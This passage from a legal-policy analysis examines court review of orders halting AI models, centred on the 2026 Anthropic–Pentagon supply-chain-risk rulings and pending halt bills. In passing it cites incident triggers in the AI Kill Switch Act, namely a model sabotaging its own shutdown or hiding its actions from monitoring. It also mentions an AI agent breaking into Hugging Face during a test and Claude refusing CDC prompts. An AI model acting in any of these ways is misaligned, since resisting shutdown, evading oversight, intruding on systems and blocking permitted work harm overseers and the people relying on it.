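The company's best arguments depend on the classified details. It cannot argue, as Anthropic did in June 2026, that other models share a weakness if nobody tells it what the weakness is. Its lawyers also cannot show that a dangerous recipe is already in textbooks if they don't know which recipe it is.

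A court could verify some of a model's abilities without learning the method. To test whether a model can break a cipher, a clerk could encrypt a random message and ask the testers to have the model recover it. If the attack was fast enough, a correct answer would prove that it worked and reveal nothing else. The clerk could run the same trial on a rival model. A court could not test biological weapons abilities this way because a real demonstration would be a crime, so the judge would have to rely on partial tests and expert opinion.

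### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Who sees the secret | Cost in secrecy | Cost in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | The judge | Low, if the summary is careful | The government writes it, and the company cannot check it |
| Cleared counsel | The judge and the company's own lawyers | Moderate, because more people could leak | The lawyers cannot consult uncleared engineers |
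| Special advocate | The judge and an independent lawyer | Fairly low | The advocate cannot take full instructions |
| Specialist court | Judges and staff used to secret cases | Lowest | The judges may hear only one side and issue secret rulings |

The authority should at least give the company an unclassified summary whenever it orders a halt, and it could write one the same night. If the summary states the type of ability, the score and the comparison with rival models, the company can at least run its own tests and offer the judge a different account.

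Cleared counsel would help the company most, especially if a cleared engineer could join the lawyers. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo have read classified evidence for years. The approach suits AI cases better than terrorism cases because the company built the model, and its engineers may be able to repair the weakness if they know what it is. The main drawback is that the executive branch grants clearances, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one. In 2025 President Trump moved to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms that had angered him, and trial judges struck down four of his orders that year. A president who wanted to punish an AI company could do the same to its lawyers.

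A special advocate would be a sensible fallback if the court chose one from people who already had clearances, as the surveillance court does with its advisers. The advocate would also need a technical expert, because a lawyer alone is unlikely to notice that testers gave the model more help than a real attacker would get. A specialist court would protect secrets best and would probably learn the subject faster. The usual reason for hearing only one side is that the target must not know about the case, but a halted company already knows. Congress could create such a court for AI and still require it to hear the company's cleared lawyers and publish a version of every ruling by a fixed date. The secret March opinion suggests that someone other than the executive would have to enforce that date.

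The hardest case is when the government refuses to give even a summary. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets judges approve summaries in place of secret documents and penalize the government, if necessary by dismissing the charges, when a substitute would be unfair. Congress could similarly tell judges to disregard any evidence against an AI model that the authority refuses to summarize. This would discourage lazy or dishonest secrecy, but it could also put a dangerous model back on sale. A compromise would let the judge read the evidence privately and keep the halt in force for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after which the halt would end unless the authority produced a summary.

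## Two courts on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic asked two federal courts to cancel the Pentagon's decision to exclude it as a security risk. The courts had much of the same evidence but reached opposite results a month apart. The dispute is the closest parallel so far to the example order, because officials acted within days, called the matter urgent and did not show the company their reasons first.

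### Two contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone and that nobody had written surveillance law with AI in mind.

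On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

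He relied on two statutes that let him exclude a supplier if this is necessary to reduce "supply chain risk" and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The statutes define that risk differently. The 2010 statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in an ordinary trial court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, requires a company to petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days to challenge an exclusion, and bars all other review. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. California developers halted by an AGI authority would often prefer to sue at home, and a clause like the one in the 2018 statute would prevent that.

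### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote it on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

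Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model does not change once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it, and that Anthropic cannot then read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The company can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin pointed out that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new version of Claude.

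The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular. Michael had written that the risk rose when the company insisted on its terms, and rose further when it began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic argued that the exclusion was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Lin asked whether the company's public criticism was a substantial motive for the exclusion and, if so, whether the government had shown that it would have excluded the company anyway.

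As evidence of motive, the judge had Hegseth's announcement, in which he attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". The government also had trouble showing that the contract dispute alone would have led to the exclusion. While the two bans were in force, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

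Lin also held that the government violated due process by acting before warning Anthropic and hearing its answer. She saw no emergency, and Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about how Claude works. She relied partly on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. That decision required the Pentagon to disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a reply before listing a firm as a "Chinese military company".

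The 2010 statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read these words as covering hidden acts, not an open disagreement about a contract. She wrote that, on the government's reading, a supplier could become a potential adversary of the United States by stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

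The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the statute and its own regulations require. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he never discussed any, even in the letters to Congress, where the statute required him to. The most obvious was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The regulations also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who held a different post.

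Lin then applied the *State Farm* test and found the decision arbitrary. She compared it with *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Michael had written his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome, and the justification kept changing. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk in model updates.

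Judges may look beyond the administrative record if there are signs of bad faith. Lin used this exception to consider Michael's "very close" email, though she said she would have reached the same result without it. The exception would matter if a president used an AGI authority against a company that had fallen out of favour, because the authority would be unlikely to put proof of its own bad motive in the record.

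### The lost claim and the bar on review

Anthropic lost its claim that President Trump had no legal power to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin followed *Dalton v. Specter*, a case about a shipyard closure, and found that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked his own constitutional authority to give the order.

The loss made little practical difference, because Lin could still rule against the agencies that carried out the order. She held that they had violated free speech and due process rights, as well as an APA clause that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. One of the agencies was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress designed to be independent but which refused a request to use Claude the day after Trump's post.

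The 2010 statute also contains a narrow bar on judicial review. It applies when the secretary has used a related power to limit disclosure of information about an exclusion, and its wording is aimed at bid protests, the challenges that losing bidders bring over government contracts. Lin's ruling has no section on the bar. The government cited its power to limit disclosure in answer to the due process claim, but she rejected that argument because it had shown no need for secrecy and had filed its whole record on the public docket. If Congress copied the clause for an AGI authority, the authority would have a reason to hide its grounds for a halt, because doing so might also keep judges from reviewing the halt.

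### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit then ruled for the government, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (25 September 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk the statute covers.

The 2018 statute has a broader definition than the 2010 one. It refers to "any person" where the older law uses "an adversary", and it covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the majority's reading of these words in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow, neither of which requires a bad motive.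 He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

On that reading, Anthropic's own account of its work was evidence against the company. It trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse some tasks, and Katsas noted that these restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users. In 2025, Claude had refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had given that episode little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

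Katsas was also unpersuaded by the lack of a remote off switch, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Rao had made a related point at the oral argument in May, calling the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

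The two courts also interpreted one incident differently. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The majority thought the executive's questions left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would work when needed. Lin stressed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

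Katsas wrote that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on "assessments of national security". He therefore accepted Hegseth's explanation that a "clean break" was better than a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. The 2018 statute requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, except when security needs are urgent. Anthropic argued that Hegseth had invoked the exception without good reason. The majority held that any error was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its evidence on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and confirmed the exclusion on 3 June.

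On free speech, Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason reprints. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, but the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only after the company refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults and thought Hegseth's post was mainly about business, since Hegseth had called the company's conduct a "textbook case" of how not to deal with the Pentagon.

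Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean something similar to sabotage and malicious functions, because the definition begins with those. According to CCIA, she concluded from the text and the legislative history that Congress was targeting "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Under the majority's reading, a supplier meets the definition if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". She did not decide the free speech claim, because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the exclusion "a spectacular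 overreach" at the argument.

### Where the rulings conflict

| | San Francisco (Lin) | Washington (Katsas and Rao) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2010 | 2018 |
| Decisions under review | The designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott by military contractors | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Source of the risk | An adversary acting covertly | Anyone who can restrict how a product works, whatever the motive |
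| Evidence | Michael's memorandum and Anthropic's account of its technology | The same memorandum, plus exchanges up to June |
| Security judgments | Deference, but the government must have an articulable basis for its fear | More deference, including on how to avoid the risk |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful, given the need for speed |
| Main reason for the exclusion | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

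The two rulings can both be right about what the statutes mean. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Each court also interpreted its statute for itself, as *Loper Bright* requires. The Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit because the judges themselves read the text broadly, not because they deferred to the Pentagon's reading.

If any supplier that builds limits into its product "manipulates" it, nearly every AI company fits the definition, because they train their models to refuse some requests. The definition then does little to restrain the secretary. The exclusion must still be necessary, with no milder measure that would work, but the majority deferred to the secretary's judgment on that. Together, the broad definition and deferential review give him much more freedom than either would alone. Congress could avoid this in an AI statute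 by defining the danger narrowly. Judges could then defer to an AGI authority's test results without letting it decide for itself which companies count as dangerous.

The disagreement over the Constitution is harder to explain away. Katsas's timeline shows that Anthropic's advocacy alone did not provoke the Pentagon, but it does not rule out that the criticism played a part once the talks failed. Michael complained about the press in the document meant to justify the decision, which is hard to reconcile with a purely contractual motive. But a military that considers a contract term essential would probably have dropped a supplier that refused it, even if the supplier had refused quietly.

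The two courts also reviewed different measures, which helps explain the result. Lin reviewed a ban covering agencies with no military role and a boycott that extended to contractors' unrelated business. The government admitted that no statute authorized the boycott. A disagreement over military uses of Claude cannot explain measures that broad, so the evidence of punishment is strongest for the decisions that only Lin reviewed.

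The conflict over notice matters more for the example order. Lin did not assume that Hegseth would have ignored Anthropic's explanation if he had heard it in time. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated Anthropic's failure to change his mind afterwards as proof that the missing notice had done no harm. But officials who have already announced a decision are unlikely to reverse it, whatever they hear. Under the majority's reasoning, an authority that issued an overnight halt could send its evidence two weeks later, reject the company's reply and then argue that the lack of a hearing had made no difference.

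### The best arguments on each side

The case for the government rests on democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how the country fights, and that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, in effect applies the usual objection to unaccountable officials to the company, since Amodei was not elected either. Ending only the Pentagon's own contracts might also fail to remove Claude, because other contractors build it into products they sell to the military.

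This shows convincingly that the Pentagon may stop using Claude, which Lin never disputed, but it is weaker as a defence of the designation. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already have ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael did not mention subcontractors as a reason in his memorandum.

The best argument for Anthropic is that the Pentagon treated an open refusal like a hidden attack. Unlike a saboteur, a company that states its limits in a contract gives the buyer a chance to go elsewhere. If both count as supply chain risks, suppliers have less reason to be candid about what their products cannot safely do. The government's conduct also suggests that it did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and agencies including the National Security Agency began using the company's newer Mythos model after the designation.

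### The petition for rehearing

In June, Anthropic filed a second petition, against the decision confirming its exclusion, and asked the D.C. Circuit to join the two, as Foretek reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). After losing, it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company received less procedural protection than the D.C. Circuit has required for suspected foreign terrorist organizations.

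Some legal commentators think the petition has a good chance of being granted. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the legislative history points to narrower threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, notes that the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and expects it to rehear this one. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

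Anthropic has won in one court but remains excluded under the other statute. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). An official with two legal grounds for a decision can lose on one and keep most of the practical effect. If Congress gave an AGI authority power to halt models but left similar powers with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, a company might have to win several lawsuits to get one model back on sale.

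### A customer and a regulator

The Pentagon was choosing what to buy, and the law gives the government much more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Katsas relied on this distinction when he wrote that the First Amendment did not force the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous. Lin held that the measures went well beyond a customer's choice and were an exercise of sovereign power. The example order is regulation, since it stops a company from selling a model to anyone. The halted company would therefore be in a stronger position than Anthropic was, although the D.C. Circuit's reasons for deferring on national security could also apply to a halt.

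Hegseth runs a cabinet department and the president can dismiss him at will, so the cases do not show how judges would treat an agency insulated from presidential control. That limitation matters less for a federal AGI authority after *Slaughter*.

Speech was also central to the dispute. Hegseth and Trump explained themselves in angry public posts that gave Lin unusually direct evidence of motive. A more careful administration could punish a company without leaving such evidence, and the company would have to win on the statute and the government's stated reasons alone.

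Finally, neither court had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. The Pentagon wanted Claude with fewer restrictions, and its evidence concerned Anthropic's reliability as a supplier. In the example order, the company would dispute test results about what its model can do, and some of those results would be classified.

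## Review at speed: stays, emergency orders and prior court approval

If the authority issued the example order on a Monday night, the company's lawyers would probably ask a judge on Tuesday for a stay, which would suspend the order while the court decided whether it was legal. The nuclear cases took between 18 months and four years to reach a final ruling, so what happens to a halted model depends mostly on the first few weeks, before any judge has studied the evidence closely.

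### The test for a stay

The Supreme Court set out the current test in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian who said he would face persecution at home, wanted to remain in the United States while an appeals court considered his case. Chief Justice Roberts listed four questions for the judge:

- Has the applicant made a strong showing that it is likely to win?
- Will it suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
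- Would a stay substantially injure the other side?
- Where does the public interest lie?

When deciding whether to grant a stay, courts give the most weight to the applicant's likelihood of success and risk of irreparable harm. A "better than negligible" chance of winning is not enough. When the government is the opponent, harm to the other side and the public interest merge into one factor. Judges apply much the same test under the APA, which lets them postpone an agency's action until they have reviewed it.

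Lost money is not usually irreparable harm, because the losing party can repay it. But the APA does not let companies claim damages from the federal government, so a halted company's lost sales normally count as irreparable.

*Nken* also shows that judges who rule quickly have to rely on statements nobody has had time to check. Roberts did not regard deportation as irreparable in itself, partly because the government had told the Court that it helped people return if they later won. In 2012 the government admitted that it had not always done so. A judge ruling within days would have to rely on the authority's account of its overnight tests in the same way.

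### When the balance of harms decides

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain two days after filing its petition. The judges refused on 8 April 2026, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult", declined to discuss who was likely to win, and considered only the harms.

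The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but considered it mainly financial. They quoted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected and noted that the dispute had made the company more popular with the public. They reasoned that a stay would force a military in the middle of a conflict to keep dealing with a supplier it no longer wanted. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon buys vital technology. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

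Judge Henderson, one of the three, concluded in September that the statute had never authorized the exclusion, which had by then been in force for more than six months. A judge can therefore leave an order in place and later decide that it was unlawful from the start.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin had already granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that works much like a stay. She found the company likely to win, and her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit's main worry therefore looks a little overstated, since a carefully worded stay need not have forced the military to buy anything. But such a stay would still have let contractors use Claude in their Pentagon work, which was a large part of what the Pentagon objected to.

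A company that received the example order would have a weaker case on the balance of harms than Anthropic did, because it would be asking to sell a model that government testers believe could help kill thousands of people.

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula that shows how the questions interact. Under it, a court grants a preliminary injunction when P × H₁ is greater than (1 − P) × H₂. P is the applicant's chance of winning, H₁ is its harm if the judge wrongly refuses, and H₂ is the other side's harm if the judge wrongly grants the request. In the earlier example order, a halt costs $500 million, and the pandemic the testers fear would do $1 trillion of damage.

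| Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage if the model stays on sale | Chance of winning the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 2% |

If both harms build up evenly over time, these thresholds are the same whether a stay lasts one month or one year. The Supreme Court has not adopted the formula, and under *Nken* a 2 percent chance would never be enough.

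The formula also favors the company too much in one respect, because it counts the danger only if the authority turns out to be legally right. A judge may cancel a halt because the authority skipped a hearing, which would leave the model just as dangerous. If the danger counts in full whoever wins, then at 1 in 1,000 the company's chance of winning could never be high enough to justify a stay. The authority therefore has a strong incentive to describe the worst case as vividly as it can. A judge could discourage this by requiring a sworn estimate from the testers, with supporting evidence, before giving the public danger much weight.

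### How fast the Anthropic cases moved

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March 2026, and both courts moved quickly. METR, which measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts a length as within reach if a model succeeds half the time. At that doubling rate, the length would increase to roughly 3.5 times its starting value in 200 days.

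| Event | Days after filing | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: preliminary injunction | 17 | 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| Washington: judges refuse a stay | 30 | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Washington: oral argument | 71 | 0.6 | 1.6 times |
| San Francisco: final ruling | 171 | 1.6 | 2.9 times |
| Washington: final ruling | 200 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |

If the best models could handle an eight-hour task when a company sued, their successors could handle a task of about 28 hours by the time of a ruling like the one in Washington. A halted model would have fallen well behind its rivals, and a company that won would get back a product worth much less. The growth rate is based on the best public models and mostly on software work, so it is only a rough guide to how fast any one product becomes outdated. On the same trend, a case as long as the three-year Yucca Mountain dispute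 would span about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

The final decision came 129 days after the oral argument, longer than the case had taken up to that point. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, the judges asked for more briefs two days after the argument. The Pentagon then confirmed the exclusion in June, which led to a second petition and another round of briefs that ended on 3 August. An agency can therefore delay a ruling by issuing a new decision during the lawsuit, even if it has good reasons to reconsider. Congress could limit this delay by requiring a ruling on the original halt by a fixed date, whatever the agency does in the meantime.

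Even a quick court win can come too late. The export restrictions that led Anthropic to disable two models on 12 June ended on 30 June, and customers had access again the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). If Anthropic had sued on the first day and won in 17 days, as it did before Judge Lin, it would have gained about a day.

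### What a court can order

When an agency loses under the APA, the court usually cancels its decision (vacatur) and sends the matter back to the agency (remand). But judges sometimes remand without vacatur, which leaves the faulty decision in force while the agency repairs it. They consider how serious the error is and how much disruption cancellation would cause. The Ninth Circuit once left an unlawful air-quality decision in place because cancelling it could have caused blackouts.

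The government asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, to remand the exclusion without vacating it. The court refused because the exclusion violated the statute itself and the government had shown no harm in the five months since the preliminary injunction. It distinguished D.C. Circuit cases, including the August ruling for the Chinese company Hesai, in which the only errors were procedural and the judges had left the government's decisions in force.

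If the authority's only mistake in the example order was to deny the company a chance to respond, a judge might well require a hearing but leave the halt in force in the meantime, so the company would win its case and still be unable to sell its model.

An injunction orders someone to act or to stop acting, and an official who disobeys can be held in contempt. Judge Lin vacated the Pentagon's decisions and also issued an injunction, because vacatur alone would not have stopped other agencies from carrying out the president's order or retaliating again. The injunction applied to the agencies but not to the president, who was not a party. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's appeal of the earlier preliminary injunction was still before the Ninth Circuit in October.

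In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which block a policy for everyone. Three trial judges had issued them against President Trump's order that agencies stop recognizing the citizenship of some children born in the United States. Justice Barrett reasoned that a judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but may not stop the government from applying a policy to everyone else. The Court left open whether the APA allows a judge to vacate a rule for everyone.

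This changes very little for the example order, since it applies to one company and an injunction for that company is complete relief. It matters more for a testing threshold that covers a dozen developers. If the only available remedy is an injunction, each developer has to sue, join a class action or keep obeying a rule that a court has found unlawful. Vacatur would free them all at once, so whether courts can still vacate rules is probably the most important question *CASA* left open for AI regulation. A president's own order is harder to cancel because the APA doesn't cover the president. A company that stays out of court to keep the government's goodwill may get no protection.

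### What a court cannot undo

No one can reverse the publication of a model's weights. People around the world can copy them within hours, and a court can order deletion only by people it can identify and reach. A stay that lets a developer publish is therefore effectively final. Even a suspension of a few days would be long enough for a release. Judges sometimes suspend an order for that long to read the papers, and Judge Lin suspended her own preliminary injunction for a week in March.

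If customers can reach a model only through the company's servers, the company can switch it off again. A judge who doubts the halt could therefore allow sales on those terms but forbid publication of the weights until the final ruling. That compromise would not help if the danger is that one customer obtains a recipe for a weapon, since the customer would keep the recipe after the model goes offline.

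A halt also causes losses that a later court victory does not repair, such as customers lost to a rival. Congress could reduce these losses by compensating companies for halts that a court later finds unlawful. The Agriculture Department already pays farmers for healthy poultry it orders destroyed to contain bird flu. Because compensation would make a company's losses repairable, judges could leave halts in force with fewer misgivings. But compensation for halting a leading model might run to billions of dollars, and officials who feared that cost might hesitate to halt a dangerous one.

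### Agency-first designs

Congress can also decide whether an order needs prior court approval. In an agency-first design, the order binds at once and the company must go to court to remove it. In a judge-first design, the government must persuade a judge before the order takes effect.

The clearest agency-first proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary could then order a response proportionate to the incident, from suspending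 certain users to a complete shutdown.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the review. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $4 billion over the 200 days that Anthropic's case took in that court, so few companies would challenge the order by disobeying it.

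The bill would not authorize the example order, which relies on test results before anything has gone wrong. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, including a model sabotaging its own shutdown, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes a similar gap. Two days before the bill appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the software platform Hugging Face, but the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

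Requiring an incident makes the secretary's decision easier to review, because a judge can ask whether something happened. It also means that the secretary may be able to act only when it is too late. But a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend in a high-stakes setting, even if it causes no damage, and a determined secretary could find one in many ordinary malfunctions.

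The bill would require the company to preserve the model's weights during a shutdown, which keeps the order reversible. But it would not specify whether the D.C. Circuit may grant a stay. Courts usually assume they can grant stays, but the government suggested in Anthropic's case that the procurement statute took this power away, and the judges left the question undecided. Congress should specify in the bill whether the court has this power.

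A Senate draft from September also appears to let the government act first. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes a plan by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar under which the government could block the release of an unsafe model and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how strong this power should be and had published no text by mid-September.

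California's proposals of 18 November are broader. They include an immediate shutdown power for emergencies and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The governor-elect has said he will work on them with the legislature from January. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that nobody has defined an emergency. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined on 19 November, likewise refers to a "serious and immediate danger" without defining it. A judge reviewing a shutdown under such wording would have little to measure it against, especially in the first few days.

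### Judge-first designs

Anthropic has proposed the opposite arrangement in a confidential draft bill, which it had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it in October. Under the bill, a judge of the federal trial court in Washington could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

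According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and Commerce would then take the evidence to the judge. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. This restriction would presumably have prevented orders like the one in June, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in the proposal.

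This design protects companies well against a president who wants to punish them, because the government has to produce evidence before it can act. It would also work better than later review for a company that would rather settle than sue. Its weakness is timing, since "imminent" may exclude an attack that would take a year to carry out, and the model stays on sale while Commerce prepares its case.

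A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. In March 1979 the government asked Judge Robert Warren, in Wisconsin, to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Warren issued a temporary order and, on 26 March, a longer one. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation, while wrongly blocking it would only restrict the press. He acted quickly enough, but his order did not bind everyone who knew the secret. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case.

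| Proposal | Who acts first | Trigger | State of play in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | In a House committee; Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends |
| Senate draft | The government | An unsafe model | No text by mid-September |
| California's proposals | The state | An emergency, undefined | Legislature to take them up from January |
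| SAFE AI Act | Probably the government | Serious and immediate danger | Outline only, 19 November |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge | Imminent risk above a fixed level of harm | Confidential draft, leaked in October |

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government halt deployment of dangerous models, The News International reports. Its sponsors outlined an update on 19 November but had not published the new text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast.

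### Twenty-four hours to decide

Congress has already written a very fast judge-first procedure for another kind of emergency. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the government take over a large financial company whose collapse could spread through the economy. The steps are as follows:

1. The Federal Reserve and, in most cases, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) recommend a takeover, each by a two-thirds vote of its board.
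2. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, makes a series of findings, including that the company is failing or close to it and that no private rescue is available.
3. If the company's board agrees, the FDIC takes over. If it refuses, the secretary files a sealed petition with the federal trial court in Washington.
4. The judge notifies the company, holds a confidential hearing and decides within 24 hours.
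5. If the judge has not ruled by then, the law grants the petition automatically.

The judge reviews only whether it was arbitrary and capricious to find that the business is a financial company and that it is failing or in danger of failing. If the judge rejects those findings, the secretary may correct and refile the petition at once. If the government wins, the company can appeal within 30 days, but no court may stay the takeover in the meantime.

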